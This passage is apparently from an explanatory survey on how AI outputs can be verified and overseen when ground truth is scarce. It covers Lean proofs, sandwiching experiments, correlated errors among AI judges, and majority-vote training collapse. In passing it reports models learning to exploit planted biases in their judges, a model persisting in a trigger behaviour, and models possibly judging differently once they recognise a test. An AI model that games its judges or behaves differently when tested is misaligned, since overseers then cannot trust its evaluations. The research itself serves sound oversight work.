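Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, accepts results verified in Lean but calls doing so an appeal to authority in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He wouldn't say he knows such a result until he had studied it and convinced himself. His description is fair for anyone who accepts a Lean proof without reading it. But this authority is unusual, because anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the check, using their own checker if they like.

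Fukui takes the other side, arguing that once people have agreed on a statement, the kernel's check can replace the referee's. He thinks human judgement is needed before the proof, to choose the statement, and afterwards, to understand why it is true. He points out that referees have often failed to settle whether a proof is correct. After years of work, the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, were only "99% certain", and a formal proof eventually removed the doubt. Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture passed peer review, but other mathematicians still don't accept it. Fukui thinks DeMillo and his colleagues were right that acceptance is a social process but wrong about where it would take place. In November, people vetted the statement and ran one another's checkers.

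Readability alone is also a poor guide to correctness. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page, human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

The two sides mostly disagree about what mathematics is for, not about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The kernel's check is enough for someone who only needs to rely on a result, but a mathematician who wants ideas for the next problem needs an explanation, which can come later. Within five days, other people had released a version of the proof about 150 times shorter than the original. There is also a 265-page guide, although it assumes thirteen steps in the central argument. Scott Aaronson, who expects the proof to stand, thinks extracting its ideas will take years.

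Whether people can read and reuse these proofs also depends on how carefully they are organised. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly is likely to cause lasting damage.

### What nobody can formalise yet

A formal proof needs a formal statement, and much of the work that people want to check has none. Mathlib still lacks definitions for parts of mathematics, but people can add them with enough effort, as the Hodge conjecture shows. In computing, a team can prove that a program meets a specification, but people have to decide what belongs in the specification. If they forget to require that a website protect its passwords, a proof that the program meets the specification won't reveal a leak.

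Claims about the physical world are a deeper problem for formal proof. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a formal proof relates formal objects to each other and can't show that any of them matches a real machine. For the old dam, Lean could prove that some formula gives a flow of 1,000 cubic metres of water a second for a spillway of a given size, but not that the formula fits this spillway or that the river records include the flood of 1998.

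No one yet has a general way to formalise the weighing of evidence. A proof assistant such as Lean can check the statistics in a medical study, but deciding whether the patients were typical takes judgement. So do most forecasts, legal arguments and research plans, and questions of value, such as how much risk to accept from a dam. Even in mathematics, no formal statement captures whether a theorem is new or important.

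Some judgements are hard to put even into ordinary prose. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain. Training a model to write clearly wouldn't help with such judgements either.

Much real work mixes these kinds of reasoning. In the dam report, Lean could verify the calculations, but the engineer could already check those fairly easily with an ordinary program. She would still have to judge the records, the choice of formula and the acceptable risk.

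## How can a verifier be tested where no one knows the right answer?

A proof checker cannot settle most of the dam report, so the engineer has to rely on a verifier that sometimes makes mistakes, and she needs to know how often it does. To measure its false positive rate, she needs answers that people know are wrong, and to measure its false negative rate, she needs answers they know are right. People have the fewest such answers for the tasks where they most need a verifier.

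Showing that a verifier has a low false positive rate also requires a large test. A verifier with false positive rate f has a (1 − f)^n chance of rejecting all n wrong proofs in a test, and this chance falls to about 5% when n is 3/f. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%, a verifier must therefore reject all of about 300 proofs known to be wrong. If one candidate in a hundred is correct, even a verifier that accepts every correct proof needs a rate of about 0.1% for 90% of the proofs it accepts to be correct. Testing for that rate takes about 3,000 wrong proofs. If an expert needs a week to confirm that each one is wrong, preparing the test takes nearly 60 years of work.

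Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. Most researchers instead test verifiers on tasks whose answers are known, but not to the people or models doing the checking.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. The model's training data includes a great deal of medical research, but also debunked studies and uninformed posts. The non-experts decide for themselves when the advice is reliable, and clinicians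 check it only afterwards. If the non-experts' method works the first time on many such tasks, people have some reason to trust it on a task that has no experts.

Samuel Bowman and others ran the first experiment in 2022 and described it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many subjects. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words.

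| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result from the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The experiment was small, with five people in each group, and the researchers left out the best participant because that person did better than the model unaided. They also showed people the correct answer after each question, so people could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, which would be impossible on a task without known answers. People were also overconfident. When a group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on stories.

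In their first study, described earlier, Recchia and colleagues asked participants questions that few could answer unaided, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. A sandwiching experiment should therefore compare assisted people with the model alone as well as with unassisted people.

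*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software. The non-expert is a user who can't fully specify the program she wants or check the result, and experts assess how closely the result matches her intentions. This task is closer to real work than answering multiple-choice questions. But every sandwiching experiment needs experts who can judge the result, so none can directly show whether a method still works once the model is better than every expert.

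### What people do with the help

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. A person who knows that a model is usually right already has a reason to believe its next answer. In the same study by Recchia and colleagues, talking to the model raised the probability people assigned to its answer from about 53% to 81%. People also moved towards wrong answers, though less than towards right ones. Reading arguments for both sides reduced this shift, but offering a bonus had no significant effect.

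Questioning the model sometimes worked. The researchers looked at 72 conversations where the model's original answer was wrong but the person answered correctly afterward. In 40 of them, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. In another 20, the model simply argued for the right answer during the conversation.

People can also make too little use of AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops where experts oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which saved no time. They later thought it more practical to check only some tests, such as those with full or zero marks, unusual answers or a failing grade from the AI. A test of a verifier that people will use should therefore include those people and give them only as much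 time as they will have in practice.

### Weak verifiers, planted errors and easy cases

Researchers can use solved problems and a deliberately weak verifier instead of looking for a task that is too hard for people. They hide the answers from the verifier and use them only to measure the results. The earlier experiment with a small AI judge of Python programs used hidden unit tests this way.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar study of medical answers, in which judges checked each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited rubric items that were wrongly credited grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answer 78.4% of the time, so the rubric seems to have left out something important. A test that only compares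 a judge's verdicts with the rubric would not detect such an omission.

Researchers can also test a verifier on unsolved problems by planting errors. If they add a false step to a proof, the proof is wrong whether or not the original was right. Planted errors can help estimate how many natural errors a verifier misses, but the estimate depends on how much harder natural errors are to find, which the test doesn't measure. Suppose a verifier finds 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, there were about 50 natural errors and it missed about 10. If natural errors are harder and it finds only 20% of them, there were about 200 and it missed about 160.

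The low false positive rate of the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, mentioned in the first section, comes from a test on wrong answers that researchers had created artificially. Subtle errors from a strong generator may be much harder to catch.

Researchers can also plant faults in the verifier to test whether people would notice a model exploiting them. In another study in the survey, researchers gave judges eight biases. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and an AI auditor that couldn't see the judge flagged all six runs. This is encouraging for auditing, but the researchers chose the biases, and real judges may have less obvious ones.

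A third approach is to train a verifier on easy problems with known answers and hope that its skill carries over to hard ones. Researchers can test this on increasingly hard problems, as long as they have the answers. The results so far are a reason for caution. GPT-4o, as reported earlier, wrongly rejected far more correct answers on hard problems than on easy ones. In another test that Gupta and Joshi cite, general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, and the best systems lost about 8. Training OSVerify's validator helped much more on Putnam problems than on research problems.

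All these tests share the further problem that a model which recognises a test may judge differently outside it.

### Can agreement between AI judges replace ground truth?

If two verifiers give opposite verdicts on 30% of answers, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of 15% or more. Nobody needs to know the right answers to work this out. Agreement among several verifiers is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

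Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, and consider two cases. In the first, their errors are independent. In the second, all three are wrong on the same 10% of answers, and on the rest each judge errs independently one time in nine.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is right | 80% | 80% |
| The majority is right | 90% | 87% |
| All three agree | 52% | 73% |
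| A unanimous verdict is wrong | 1.5% | 14% |
| The majority of a very large panel is right | 100% | 90% |

The judges with shared errors agree more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that a verdict is right, so someone who saw only the verdicts might well prefer the worse panel.

Kohli measured how far real judges' errors overlap, using nine models from seven developers. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the truth. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is given by Kish's formula,

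n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%). Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped, and having the judges reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

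Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. The judges' errors might overlap more or less on proofs or long reports, which Kohli didn't test.

Choosing judges from different developers isn't enough to solve the problem. In Kohli's main test, pairs from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that such shared blind spots will create false confidence when companies use AI to check AI.

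### Are models becoming more alike?

Accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they do so on 91%, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect, which gives a score of (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a refined version of this measure that also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

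Researchers studied 130 models and found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. They also found that judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Judges still favored similar models after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy. If the trend toward similar mistakes has continued in newer models, agreement between leading judges has become weaker evidence that an answer is correct, even as the judges have improved.

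A second model can still help to find errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second calculate how probable each word of the answer was. They combined these probabilities into a perplexity,

exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability the second model assigns to each word or part of a word. A one-word answer to which it gives a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, and one to which it gives a 1% chance has a perplexity of 100. In their example, a Llama model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gives "1942" a low probability, which flags the error.

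On MMLU questions, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. A more capable second model didn't improve the signal. Pairs of models 6 points apart in accuracy did as well as pairs 47 points apart, and some of the best results came from models of similar size from different families. On trivia questions, however, a stronger second model helped. The average AUROC was 0.78 for pairs with large gaps in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs with small ones.

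This is useful evidence that a verifier needn't always be larger than the generator, but it comes only from models with at most 8 billion parameters, in pairs where the second model was at least as accurate as the first. The models in the best pair of similar size also differed in ability, with the second answering 72% of the MMLU questions correctly and the first 56%. When two models had nearly the same accuracy on trivia and seemed to lack the same facts, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing.

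Gorbett and Jana's results are compatible with Kohli's, because a second model can detect many of the errors that only the first model makes while missing every error that both make.

### Occasional trusted checks

During training, a model can answer a problem many times and be rewarded for the attempts that match its most common answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained this way on hard competition problems eventually gave almost the same answer every time, while its accuracy fell to zero.

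Majority voting, which rewards a model's answers for matching its most common one, can give mostly correct rewards early in training even when the majority is usually wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. When the model's wrong answers differ from one another, few of them match a wrong majority, so most correctly earn no reward. This protection weakens as the answers converge. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers haven't settled when training without labels works.

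In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a limited number of true answers could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen models on mathematics problems, using true answers for 20% of them and, in most versions, majority answers for the rest. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Problems with true answers | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
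|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen using the answer key | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by their method, CARE | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Training with randomly chosen labels still collapsed, while training with CARE remained stable.

The method looks for problems where a true answer would change the training signal most. Wang and colleagues measure the change as

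√(sum of (A_i − Ã_i)²),

where A_i is the advantage of attempt *i* with the true answer and Ã_i its advantage with the majority answer. Suppose that out of eight attempts, five give the same wrong answer, two give the right one and one gives another wrong answer. Majority voting rewards the five, the true answer would reward the two, and the change is about 5.3. If none of the eight is right, the true answer rewards nothing and the change is only 2.8. If the majority is right, the change is zero. A label is therefore most valuable when the model sometimes finds the right answer but more often gives one particular wrong answer.

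Calculating this exactly requires the true answer, so CARE trains small classifiers to predict it from signs such as the distribution and length of the answers. It also keeps the majority answers that seem reliable and drops doubtful problems for which it has no label. Part of its advantage comes from dropping these problems, since the other ways of choosing labels also worked better when training used only the labelled problems.

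Trusted checks can also be used on only some training steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments with planted verifier errors, such as the "python" rule, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to get past a plateau, so learning was only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger. For some mathematics problems, Lean can provide the trusted check. A system that required a Lean proof before relying on a majority answer scored an average of 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the answer key.

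All these experiments took their trusted answers from existing answer keys or programs, so the answers were easy to get. Wang and colleagues had about 17,000 training problems, and labeling 20% of them requires about 3,400 labels. If each label took an expert a week, that would be 65 years of expert time. For work like the dam report, developers could collect far fewer labels, and the classifiers they use to choose what to label would have far fewer examples to learn from.
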